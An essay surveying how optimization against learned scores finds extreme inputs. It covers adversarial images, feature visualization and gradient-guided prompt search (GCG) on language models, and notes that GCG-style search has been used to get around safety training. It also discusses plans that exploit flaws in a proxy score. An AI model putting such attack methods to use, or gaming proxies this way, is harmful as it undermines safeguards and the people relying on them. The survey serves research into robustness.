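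For comparison, they tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. The one-step method still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, and none of the random static fooled it. However, the network generalized poorly, and deeper networks of this kind were difficult to train. Of the explanations considered here, linearity most directly supports edge instantiation, because a nearly linear score keeps rising as an input moves away from familiar inputs. It also suggests that developers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing rougher scores, since the smoothness that helps a searcher is a by-product of making networks trainable.

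In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to patterns that predict an image's class but that people don't use. They altered training images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had given it. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must contain patterns that predict the class.

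If that is right, more photographs from the same source won't necessarily fix the proxy, because the patterns help classify those photographs too. As with clicks on a website, an optimizer can strengthen a pattern without producing what it normally indicates. But the experiment concerns small changes, so it doesn't show what the patterns do far from the data.

One geometric explanation is that adversarial examples arise because the input space has many dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on a million points, made no errors on ten million random test points. Its learned boundary was still wrong along most of its axes, and it would misclassify some points on the spheres themselves. These mistakes were in-distribution but too rare to appear in the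 random test.

According to Bastounis and colleagues' summary of the theory, if any model misclassifies a small constant fraction of such a sphere, a change proportional in size to 1/√n is enough, on average, to cause an error. With n = 150,528 inputs, 1/√n is about a quarter of one percent of the radius. In this setting a larger option space offers less protection, because it brings the nearest error closer to a typical point.

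Their survey describes a simpler case of the same geometry. If the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points lie close to the equator, so a small change can flip the label even for a perfect classifier. But in this case the correct label flips too, whereas an altered panda is still a panda. Photographs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. The survey also includes a theorem about specially constructed data on which every accurate network of a given size must be fragile, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable. The geometry therefore explains how errors can be close to nearly every input, but it doesn't prove that every classifier has such errors.

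The newest of these explanations is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a hundred unrelated features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.05. An attacker who raises each by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the gibbon score without adding anything that looks like a gibbon. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found that changing the overlap in small artificial networks changed their robustness, and that training for robustness changed the overlap. They also saw the second effect in an ordinary image classifier.

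If overlap is the main cause, networks with more room for each feature could be harder to exploit, which would make this the most hopeful explanation for someone designing a proxy. Overlap would also explain why many perturbations look like noise. These causes can coexist, and none of them supports the objector's view that the large number of possible images offers protection.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation applies specifically to fooling images. A classifier learns only where to draw lines between classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that contains lions. They suggested that a model that also estimates how probable an image is could discount improbable ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such generative model on small perturbations and found a 97.5% error rate. This shows that generative training alone isn't enough, but it doesn't test the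 suggested discount, which would matter most for images that are nothing like the data.

### Training against the attacks

The obvious remedy is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with digits, and the error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. They also trained a network to reject random static, which it did without a single error, but one gradient step applied to the static could still fool it. Training on randomly sampled inputs had not protected the network against inputs found by gradient search.

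Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar by retraining networks with a new class for fooling images. For LeNet, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, as evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the new class, so it had at least partly learned to detect the style of the pattern-making program. Retraining might protect less against a search that produces images in a different style.

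Averaging the outputs of several networks also gave limited protection. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, and a one-step attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An attack on a single network might have reached that confidence for more classes.

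Researchers now compare defences on a standard test in which no colour value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. The benchmark RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, within that limit and counts how many images a classifier still labels correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by adversarially training larger models on more data. They predicted from trend lines that further scaling would slowly raise robust accuracy towards a plateau near 90%. Good classifiers label well over 90% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

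Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported robust accuracy of about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. By their own comparison, the best earlier results were about 73% and 42%. Their method shows a network several resolutions of an image at once and combines predictions from the network's layers. But Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, designed attacks that reduced the defence's robust accuracy to less than 15% on both datasets. The network could still be made to misclassify images, but the original attacks had failed because the defence obscured the gradient. Results on a fixed set of attacks are therefore upper limits on robustness, and a better search can lower them. According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, attacks and defences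 had both advanced "without a clear winner".

Even a perfect result on this test would cover only images very close to real photographs. Adversarial training works there because the trainer can assume that a slightly altered photo of a panda should keep its label. Far from the data, there is no original label to copy, so a person would have to judge every new kind of option the search found. For a proxy that scores plans or designs, those judgments may be slow, expensive or wrong.

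Scale has changed the kinds of mistakes networks make. In 2023, Google researchers tested a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, an image network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They used pictures in which an object's outline belongs to one class and its surface texture to another. The network went by shape in 87% of its decisions, compared with 96% for people. Earlier networks had relied much more on texture. This makes its perception of unusual pictures more human, but nobody had optimized those pictures to fool it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that models ranging from small classifiers to large ones such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text, are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

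Images far from any photograph can also still fool image classifiers. The opening illustration of *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), a paper on planning with learned models, shows a mosaic of coloured blocks optimized against the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which labels it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in 2014, in an older type of network. The mosaic is a single example, and ViT-B/16 is far smaller than the largest vision models, so it doesn't show how hard those would be to fool in this way.

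### Effects on people

Adversarial examples made to fool image classifiers can also mislead people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues optimized perturbations against several networks at once and showed the images to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations shifted the volunteers' choices towards the wrong class. With so little time, people perhaps rely on a first pass of visual processing that resembles a classifier more than careful looking does.

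In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The picture didn't have to contain a cat, but one version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards that label. People chose that version more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

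The effect on people is much weaker than the effect on networks. People showed only a slight preference in a forced choice, whereas a network may classify a vase as a cat with high confidence. People who can look for as long as they like still name the object correctly. The comparison is also uneven, because no one can run backpropagation through a person. The experimenters instead computed their gradients on artificial networks and relied on some of the effect carrying over to human vision, so their results don't show how far a search aimed directly at human judgment could go.

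## What does feature visualization show about where the search ends?

Activation maximization optimizes an input to make the activity of a chosen unit or output of a network as large as possible. A unit's activity has no built-in upper limit, unlike the probabilities in the fooling-image experiments. Researchers use the method to learn what a unit responds to, and they call the resulting pictures feature visualizations. They have tried many ways of running the search to get pictures that people can recognize, and the results show how much the endpoint depends on the set-up.

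### Climbing the activity of one unit

The search usually starts from random noise. The network computes the unit's activity on that image, and backpropagation gives the slope of the activity with respect to every colour value. The program adds a small multiple of each slope to the corresponding value, then repeats the process with the new image. In symbols, x becomes x + η ∂f/∂x, where x is the image, f is the unit's activity and η sets the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that this resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. They take 1,000 steps per picture.

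Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that this plain version produces an unrecognizable image full of high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a few pixels and look like noise. A longer search also brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reported that plain optimization often produces the same artifacts.

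Part of the noise comes from the design of many image networks. To save computation, a network may apply a filter only at every second pixel position. A filter three pixels wide then covers every second pixel in a row twice and the pixels in between once. The backward pass sums the contributions from all positions, so the gradient has a fine grid pattern even if the filter is smooth. Each step adds some of that grid to the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important cause but not the full explanation. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks are sensitive to fine patterns in general, whereas photographs consist mostly of coarse ones. Training on photographs may therefore do little to limit how a unit responds to strong fine patterns.

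### Ways to suppress the noise

Blurring the image after every step weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Olah and colleagues note that this is equivalent to subtracting from the score a penalty that grows with frequency. Blurring also weakens edges, which real objects have.

Random shifts suppress the noise in a different way. Before each step, the program moves the image a few pixels in a random direction, and it may also rotate or rescale it slightly. If a pattern alternates between light and dark columns one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps light and dark. The pattern then subtracts from a linear score what it added before, so on average it contributes nothing. The same shift hardly changes a column 50 pixels wide. The search therefore favours patterns whose effect doesn't depend on exact alignment.

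A frequency-space parametrization keeps the score the same but changes the variables that the search adjusts. The program describes the image as a sum of waves and scales them so that, in typical photographs, all frequencies have equal energy. Suppose the strength of a wave with f cycles across the image is z/f, and the search adjusts z. The score's slope with respect to z is 1/f times its slope with respect to the wave's strength, and a change in z changes the strength by 1/f as much. So under plain gradient steps, the wave grows 1/f² times as fast as it would if the search adjusted its strength directly. If the slopes with respect to strength are equal, a wave with 50 cycles grows 1/2,500 as fast as a wave with one cycle.

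This parametrization keeps every image available and does not change which one scores highest, but it can change which local maximum the search approaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it did this or merely sped up the search. It seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other constraints, but their searches also kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps. Their published pictures, made with 2,560 steps, therefore come from searches that had not finished. If the parametrization only slows the growth of noise, a longer search could bring the noise back.

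A learned image prior restricts the search much more. The program searches among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic images, or adds a term to the score that rewards realism. Olah and colleagues found that this gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the prior. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), some recent methods optimize a prompt for a diffusion model, a type of image generator that keeps the picture natural. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside a diffusion model. Its search starts from a picture already steered towards the feature and applies several further constraints.

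In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect reference photographs and optimize an image until the activity it produces in the network has a similar distribution to the activity those photographs produce. This replaces maximization, so a pattern that excites a unit far more than any reference photograph does counts against the image. Olah and colleagues describe feature visualization methods as a spectrum from unconstrained search to picking examples from a dataset. *VITAL* is close to the dataset end.

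Some extremes remain even with frequency-space parametrization and random shifts. Zhu and Cangelosi's pictures for the class "ladybug" show red and black spots in all four networks they tested, but MobileNet, the smallest, tends to fill the image with several ladybugs. Görgün and colleagues also report that older methods produce repetitive patterns on modern networks. If a score adds up a unit's response at every position, each extra copy of the pattern raises it, even when noise is suppressed.

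### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced recognizable pictures without a trained generator or reference photographs. They scored images with CLIP, which converts an image or a text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the image and a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

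They write the image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. The smallest component is one coloured cell, and the largest has a cell for every pixel. The program enlarges each component to full size, adds them together, and applies a smooth function that keeps every colour value between 0 and 1:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P<sub>r</sub>))

Here P<sub>r</sub> is the component with r cells along each side. Backpropagation runs through this formula as well, so each step adjusts all the components at once.

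The search takes 100 plain gradient steps. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels, adds random noise, and averages the gradients from three CLIP models. In total, this takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, which run in seconds on one graphics processor. A single CLIP model is enough, although Fort and Whitaker found that some worked badly for no obvious reason.

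They compared the full method with simpler versions to see which parts mattered. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding the shifts, the random noise and the extra models produced some structure but no coherent picture. The result looked natural once the components were added as well. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had earlier separated the steps further, using a caption about the University of Cambridge. Random noise during the search produced a hint of structure, shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and the components completed the picture. They also used the method against seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with only 50 steps. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly identified what was in all eight resulting pictures.

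The finished images also have a power spectrum like that of photographs. Their power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f², whereas pure pixel noise has equal power at all frequencies. This is weaker evidence than the pictures, because the spectrum doesn't capture how the waves line up, so a random, cloudy texture that depicts nothing can have the same spectrum.

Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why the components work so well, but simple arithmetic explains part of it. Each cell of an r-by-r component covers about (224/r)² pixels, and its slope is the sum of theirs. If all those slopes agree, a step on the 8-by-8 component changes the image 784 times as much as the same step on the full-resolution component. For the single cell, the factor is 50,176. If the slopes alternate from pixel to pixel, they cancel within each large cell, and only the finest components respond.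 Broad shapes therefore form long before fine noise can build up. (The factors are approximate, because resizing smooths the cells and the tanh function limits large values.)

When an image is built from components at every resolution from 1 to 224, the search adjusts about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image has colour values. The set of possible images stays the same, because the full-resolution component alone can produce any image. The search now ends at a picture of a volcano instead of noise, so neither the number of variables nor the number of possible images predicts how strange the result will be.

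The score only loosely constrains which image the search ends at. An image has 150,528 colour values and its embedding has 512 numbers, so for almost any image there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding nearly the same. According to Fort and Whitaker, the images that match an embedding include both interpretable pictures and noise. The result also depends on the starting image. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a painting of Isaac Newton and optimized towards "Albert Einstein", the search mainly changed the face.

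But the new set-up didn't remove every shortcut. CLIP gives a high score to a picture of the words in the caption, so Fort and Whitaker added a second caption, "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight to discourage writing. They added another negative caption, "multiple exposure", to keep several images from being overlaid in one. Clearly printed words look nothing like pixel noise, and the shifts and components don't prevent them, so Fort and Whitaker had to notice the problem and change the score.

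### The same search inside a language model

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model that processes text and images through 34 layers. They recorded the activity that a word such as "Jupiter" produced at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then adjusted a grey image over 600 steps to align the activity it produced at that layer with the word's. They repeated this for over 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, what each image showed.

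When given hints such as "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons at the first layer. Guessing alone would get a quarter of the seasons right. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at almost every layer. Many images contained the written word instead of the thing, as with CLIP.

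At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply for nearly every category that had done well earlier. In a separate test that may explain the drop, Wybitul and colleagues compared the activity for "apple" and "orange" with the activity for 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. From about layer 15 to layer 22, the activity for both words matched the activity for noise better than the activity for the photographs. The components and shifts had worked well where the score ranked the right photographs above the wrong ones, but they did not prevent the drop in recognition where the score ranked noise above photographs of fruit. In another model, InternVL 3 8B, the middle layers showed no such reversal, and the animal images stayed recognizable throughout. A good parametrization can help choose among high-scoring inputs, but it doesn't ensure that any of them are good.

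### Recognizable but still extreme

An image can be recognizable and still be far from anything in the training data. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studied the method of Olah and colleagues with its usual constraints. A simple classifier distinguished images produced during the search from real photographs with 99.49% accuracy. Throughout the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, a visualization of crocodiles produced activity no closer to that produced by crocodile photographs than pictures of flowers or pizza did.

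They also found that visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. So if the score has no ceiling, the search goes beyond the ordinary range even when its designers try to keep the image natural, as edge instantiation predicts. With these constraints, the search often produces exaggerations instead of noise. In *Probing the Probes*, images optimized for concepts such as "car" and "cat" were hard to interpret but showed exaggerated features related to the concept.

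Geirhos and colleagues used the gap in activity to show that a network's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to its extremes. They modified one layer of ResNet-50, adding parts that stay inactive unless activity exceeds the highest level recorded for natural images. The network's accuracy on photographs did not change, but the visualizations of all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical. Nobody would expect training to produce this arrangement by chance, but it proves that two scores can agree on every tested photograph and have completely different maxima.

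Geirhos and colleagues did not test Direct Ascent Synthesis, whose images may be closer to photographs. Fort and Whitaker compared versions by how the images look, which doesn't show whether the natural-looking images score as high as the noise. If the noise scores higher, the set-up has kept the search away from the highest-scoring option, and a more thorough search might still find it.

### Where the constraint came from

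These experiments lend real support to scepticism about edge instantiation. With the same score and the same possible images, one set-up leads to noise and another to a volcano, so the objective alone doesn't force a limited search to a bizarre result. The constraint is also short and general. Fort and Whitaker relied on two facts about images, that they have structure at every scale and that shifting them slightly doesn't change what they show, without describing volcanoes to the program. The same constraint worked for landscapes, city skylines and, less perfectly, national flags.

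But people chose this rule because they already knew what a natural image looks like. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, argues that researchers keep a change to the method only if it makes the pictures more intelligible to them. They are therefore running a second search, over methods, and scoring the results by their own judgment. The essay concludes that intelligible pictures don't prove that networks are intelligible. For the same reason, they don't prove that unconstrained optimizers end at ordinary solutions, and without the rule the search usually produced noise.

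To develop a similar constraint for plans, people would first need to recognize a bad plan quickly and easily, before anyone acts on it. A researcher can see at a glance that an image is noise, and so can try dozens of set-ups in a day. But a plan's harm may come from its effects years later, or from one step among thousands. Another model could judge the plans, but GPT-5 recognized many of Wybitul and colleagues' images that people would not easily recognize. A constraint tuned to satisfy such a judge could let through plans that only the judge approves of.

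Good plans would also need to share a simple property that bad, high-scoring plans lack. The closest counterpart to random shifts is to vary the details, such as by making a delivery late, and keep only plans that still score well. This would remove plans that depend on a precise coincidence or a small error in a forecast. But suppose a hospital's proxy objective is short recorded waiting times, and a plan tells staff to record patients as arriving only when a doctor is free. The plan scores well however the details vary, and it consists of ordinary administrative steps. Like the written word in CLIP's images, it exploits a stable flaw in the score, so someone would have to notice the flaw and correct it.

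The proxy would have to give good plans high scores, since the method failed in Gemma's middle layers, where the score favoured noise. The constraint would also have to hold as the search grew stronger. A parametrization that only slows progress towards bad plans protects people only while the number of steps is limited. A penalty in the score, or a rule that excludes some plans, could work for longer if it is accurate for plans nobody has tried.

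Finally, the constraint must leave room for good plans that are unfamiliar. Blurring removes real edges along with noise, and Görgün and colleagues' method needs reference photographs of what it will draw. People can supply hundreds of photographs of dogs, but if nobody has yet achieved a goal, there are no successful plans to use as references. Plans for similar goals would pull the search back towards methods people already know.

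## What happens when the options are discrete, as in text prompts?

Researchers have found a way to use gradients to search for text prompts, and the prompts they find are often unreadable. Text is harder to search this way than images because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". If this had made gradients useless for text, a large space of discrete options might still have given the protection that the objection claims.

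### Ranking every swap with one gradient

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The score changes smoothly with these numbers, so backpropagation can calculate a gradient with respect to them, although most such lists don't correspond to any token. Suppose that the token at one position has the embedding e, that a possible replacement has the embedding w, and that g is the gradient at that position. The estimated effect of the swap on the score is

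g · (w − e)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, let g = (2, −1) and e = (1, 1). Then a replacement at (3, 1) should raise the score by 4, and one at (1, 4) should lower it by 3.

One backward pass gives g for every position, so the program can estimate the effect of every single-token swap without running the model again. It then runs the model on a few of the most promising new prompts and keeps the best. In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used version, the program shortlists the top few hundred tokens for each position and tests swaps chosen at random from the shortlists. Researchers have also used this family of methods to get around models' safety training.

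With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible prompts. One backward pass ranks all 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps. A search that runs for 500 rounds and tries 256 swaps in each makes 128,000 evaluations, or one for every 10<sup>85</sup> possible prompts. Evaluating every swap in every round would take 320 million evaluations, so the gradient reduces the number by a factor of 2,500. That reduction is large in practice but tiny compared with 10<sup>85</sup>. As with the linear score, the search avoids most of the space mainly because it improves one prompt a little at a time.

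In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used an even smaller search, with at most 50 rounds of 256 trials (12,800 evaluations), to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce a chosen continuation word for word.

### Why the program still has to try the swaps

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from the old embedding to the new one, but it can change in between. Suppose the score changes by 3t − 5t² as t goes from 0 at the old token to 1 at the new one. The slope at the start is 3, so the estimated gain is 3, but the swap actually lowers the score by 2. The score would improve at t = 0.3, but there is no token there. A program that always accepted the top-ranked swap could therefore easily make its prompt worse. A trial avoids this error by measuring the score at the new token itself.

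Testing each swap before accepting it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best prompt. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that an important word may consist of two tokens. Changing either one alone spoils the word, so the search rejects both swaps even if changing the two together would raise the score. Their searches often got stuck at such local peaks. In 60 runs on the same unit of a network, each starting from a different random prompt, the highest activity reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

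This supports the more careful objection that local peaks stop a limited search. But each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so all 60 runs would take less than three and a half hours. Someone who wants an extreme prompt can restart the search and keep the best result.

Another approach lets the embeddings vary freely and rounds them to the nearest tokens at the end, but rounding often destroys most of the gain. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps a freely varying copy of the prompt throughout the search. Each step rounds the copy, calculates the gradient at the rounded prompt, and applies it to the unrounded copy. Small changes accumulate in the unrounded copy until a different token becomes the nearest one, and the program doesn't have to try a batch of candidates at every step.

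### Prompts for facts, pictures and single units

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradient-guided search to find out which facts BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, had learned. A handwritten prompt for a musician's genre is "X plays ___ music". For each of 41 kinds of fact, they used up to 1,000 known examples to search for five or seven tokens to replace the handwritten wording. On separate test facts, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with the prompts found by search, compared with 31.1% with the handwritten ones.

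Shin and colleagues' prompt for an athlete's position was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but full of sports words. Edge instantiation would lead us to expect high-scoring solutions to look odd, as this one does. But on average, the odd prompts were also better than ordinary ones at the real aim, recalling facts outside the training set. Some of this gain may be less impressive than it looks, because when one answer was very common in the training data, the search often just made that answer more likely. Handwritten prompts were still far better for some facts, such as which country a city is the capital of.

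Wen and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the image generator Stable Diffusion imitate a given picture. Their proxy was the similarity that CLIP computes between the prompt and the picture. They ran 3,000 search steps per picture on 100 pictures from each of four collections, then compared the generated images with the originals using a larger CLIP model not used in the search. On pictures from the web, optimized prompts of eight tokens scored 0.697. A tool that combines automatic captions with a large bank of collected phrases scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens, but only 0.539 when limited to eight. The optimized prompts mixed gibberish with informative words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture that showed both.

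Allowing longer prompts kept improving the proxy score, but the generated images matched the originals best at about 16 tokens. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Beyond about 16 tokens, the larger option space gave the search more ways to raise the proxy score without improving the images, contrary to the objection that a large option space protects against extreme solutions.

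Thompson and colleagues adapted feature visualization to text and called the method "dreaming". They searched for 12-token prompts that strongly activate a chosen unit in Pythia-12B, an open language model. One unit responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the search produced prompts that combine several of them, such as "i.e. for example", which activate it even more. It also produced misspellings such as "exmaple". At an ordinary level of fluency, the optimized prompts produced activity 1 to 1.5 units higher than anything in 500 million tokens of training text. These prompts exaggerate something recognizable, as the pictures crowded with ladybugs do.

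The search also took obvious shortcuts. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that would make "dog" the most likely next word, the program often repeated "dog" until they banned the word from prompts. Shin and colleagues had also banned proper nouns and the answers in their training data, to stop the search from putting common answers into the prompt. In both cases, the researchers recognized the shortcut and knew how to exclude it.

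### An error or a code?

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested whether unreadable prompts can replace ordinary ones. They took 100 instructions, generated 100 answers to each with the chat model Vicuna-7B, and searched for a different prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They compared prompts by KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned a string of fragments ending in "stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 nats (a unit of information). GPT-4, given the same answers, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3 nats. GPT-4 couldn't test its suggestions on Vicuna, so the comparison favours the search.

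When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, it found a closer match than the suggestion itself for 92% of the instructions. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it found a closer match than GPT-4's suggestion for only 54%. The searches for fooling images started from noise or simple patterns, which left open whether a search that starts from an ordinary option would stay near it. The searches that started from GPT-4's suggestions began with an ordinary sentence and typically still ended at an unreadable one.

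If the strings only exploited errors peculiar to Vicuna, they should fail on other models. Melamed and colleagues tried them on several and had GPT-4 grade the answers. It gave the top mark to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This suggests that the strings carry some meaning that many models can use. It isn't conclusive, because the strings could also exploit errors that the models share, as image classifiers with different designs do.

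Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that garbled prompts are a code. They searched for garbled strings from which Vicuna and another small model could reconstruct an ordinary passage, then gave the strings to five other models and asked plain questions about the content. To rule out prior knowledge, one set of passages described things that don't exist. The models answered 80% of the questions about this set correctly from the garbled strings, 98% from the original passages, and 54% from the same words in random order with extra symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. The search began from shuffled words, so the improvement over shuffled words shows that the search added information other models could use.

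But the strings still contained many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues removed those words from the search, the results became much worse. They also found that a model's internal activity for a garbled passage came to resemble its activity for the original mainly after the question appeared. The model seems to pick out keywords and use the question to work out how they fit together, which is closer to reading damaged text than to reading a separate language.

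Rakotonirina and colleagues examined what each token did in such prompts. They studied 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, keeping only those that reproduced the chosen continuation exactly, so their findings describe successful searches. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt consisted of fragments such as "autoimmune" and "antibodies" followed by "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

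They then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the output unchanged, and those substitutes were mostly related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others had hundreds of unrelated substitutes but still couldn't be left out. Melamed and colleagues had found that replacing a token with a marker for unknown text usually disturbed an optimized prompt more than an ordinary one. The two results are compatible, because a token may have harmless substitutes even if replacing it with that marker does damage.

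Ordinary text behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete, on average, 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the output, and the last token again mattered most. The unreadable prompts therefore seem to exploit how models process all text, not a separate malfunction. "Error" is a misleading word when a model responds to "stars efect" by explaining how stars form, since a helpful person might do the same. But "code" suggests stable rules that someone could learn, and the evidence for these is weak. The four researchers could often pick out the important tokens, but only after seeing the output, which someone checking prompts in advance would not have.

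### What readable text costs

A fluency penalty lowers the score of improbable text. Thompson and colleagues measure the average surprise per token with Pythia-12B itself, multiply it by a weight, and subtract the result from a unit's activity. They try eight weights in parallel, from 0.1 to 10, because they can't tell in advance which will work best. They report fluency as perplexity, where 100 means the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely ones. Typical 12-token passages from the training data have a perplexity of about 40. The table shows one run for each of six units.

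| Layer of the unit | Highest activity with perplexity below 100 | Highest activity found | Perplexity of that prompt | Share kept by the fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 | 6% |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 | 73% |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 | 84% |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 | 48% |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 | 66% |

These figures vary widely, and because the search often gets stuck, another run could give different ones. A separate comparison by Thompson and colleagues shows more clearly where the extra score comes from. They searched for prompts that pushed the model's internal activity in random directions, and also scanned 100 million tokens of training text for the passages that pushed it furthest in those directions. Without a limit on fluency, the search did better. When they counted only reasonably ordinary prompts,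 the scan did slightly better, so the search's advantage in this test came entirely from unusual text.

Melamed and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Adding a fluency penalty produced fewer strange tokens, but the plain search came closer to the original instruction in 70% of cases. Removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, to leave mostly common pieces of English, reduced the number of special characters in the prompts but made no statistically significant difference to how well the search did. For a 20-token prompt, removing those tokens makes the option space about 300,000 times smaller.

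Higher-scoring prompts aren't always stranger. *ADAPT* (2026) examined prompts for 60 internal features of a language model, and three raters judged how clearly each prompt showed the pattern its feature responds to. With GCG and no fluency penalty, prompts that activated a feature more strongly were also easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Some meaningless prompts may therefore come from searches that got stuck early, and a stronger search would improve them. But a pattern can be obvious in very unnatural text, such as "i.e. for example", so a high rating doesn't mean that a prompt was natural. One rater was also an author, and the study had added ten features because their prompts scored highly.

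In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue that a plain search produces unreadable prompts because it has the wrong objective. It looks for the prompt that makes an answer most likely, without considering whether anyone would write that prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular prompt led to the answer is proportional to the probability of the answer given the prompt, times the probability of the prompt itself. Suppose a garbled prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.9 but has a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> as a piece of text, while a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>. The readable question is then more than 10<sup>27</sup> times as likely to have led to the answer.

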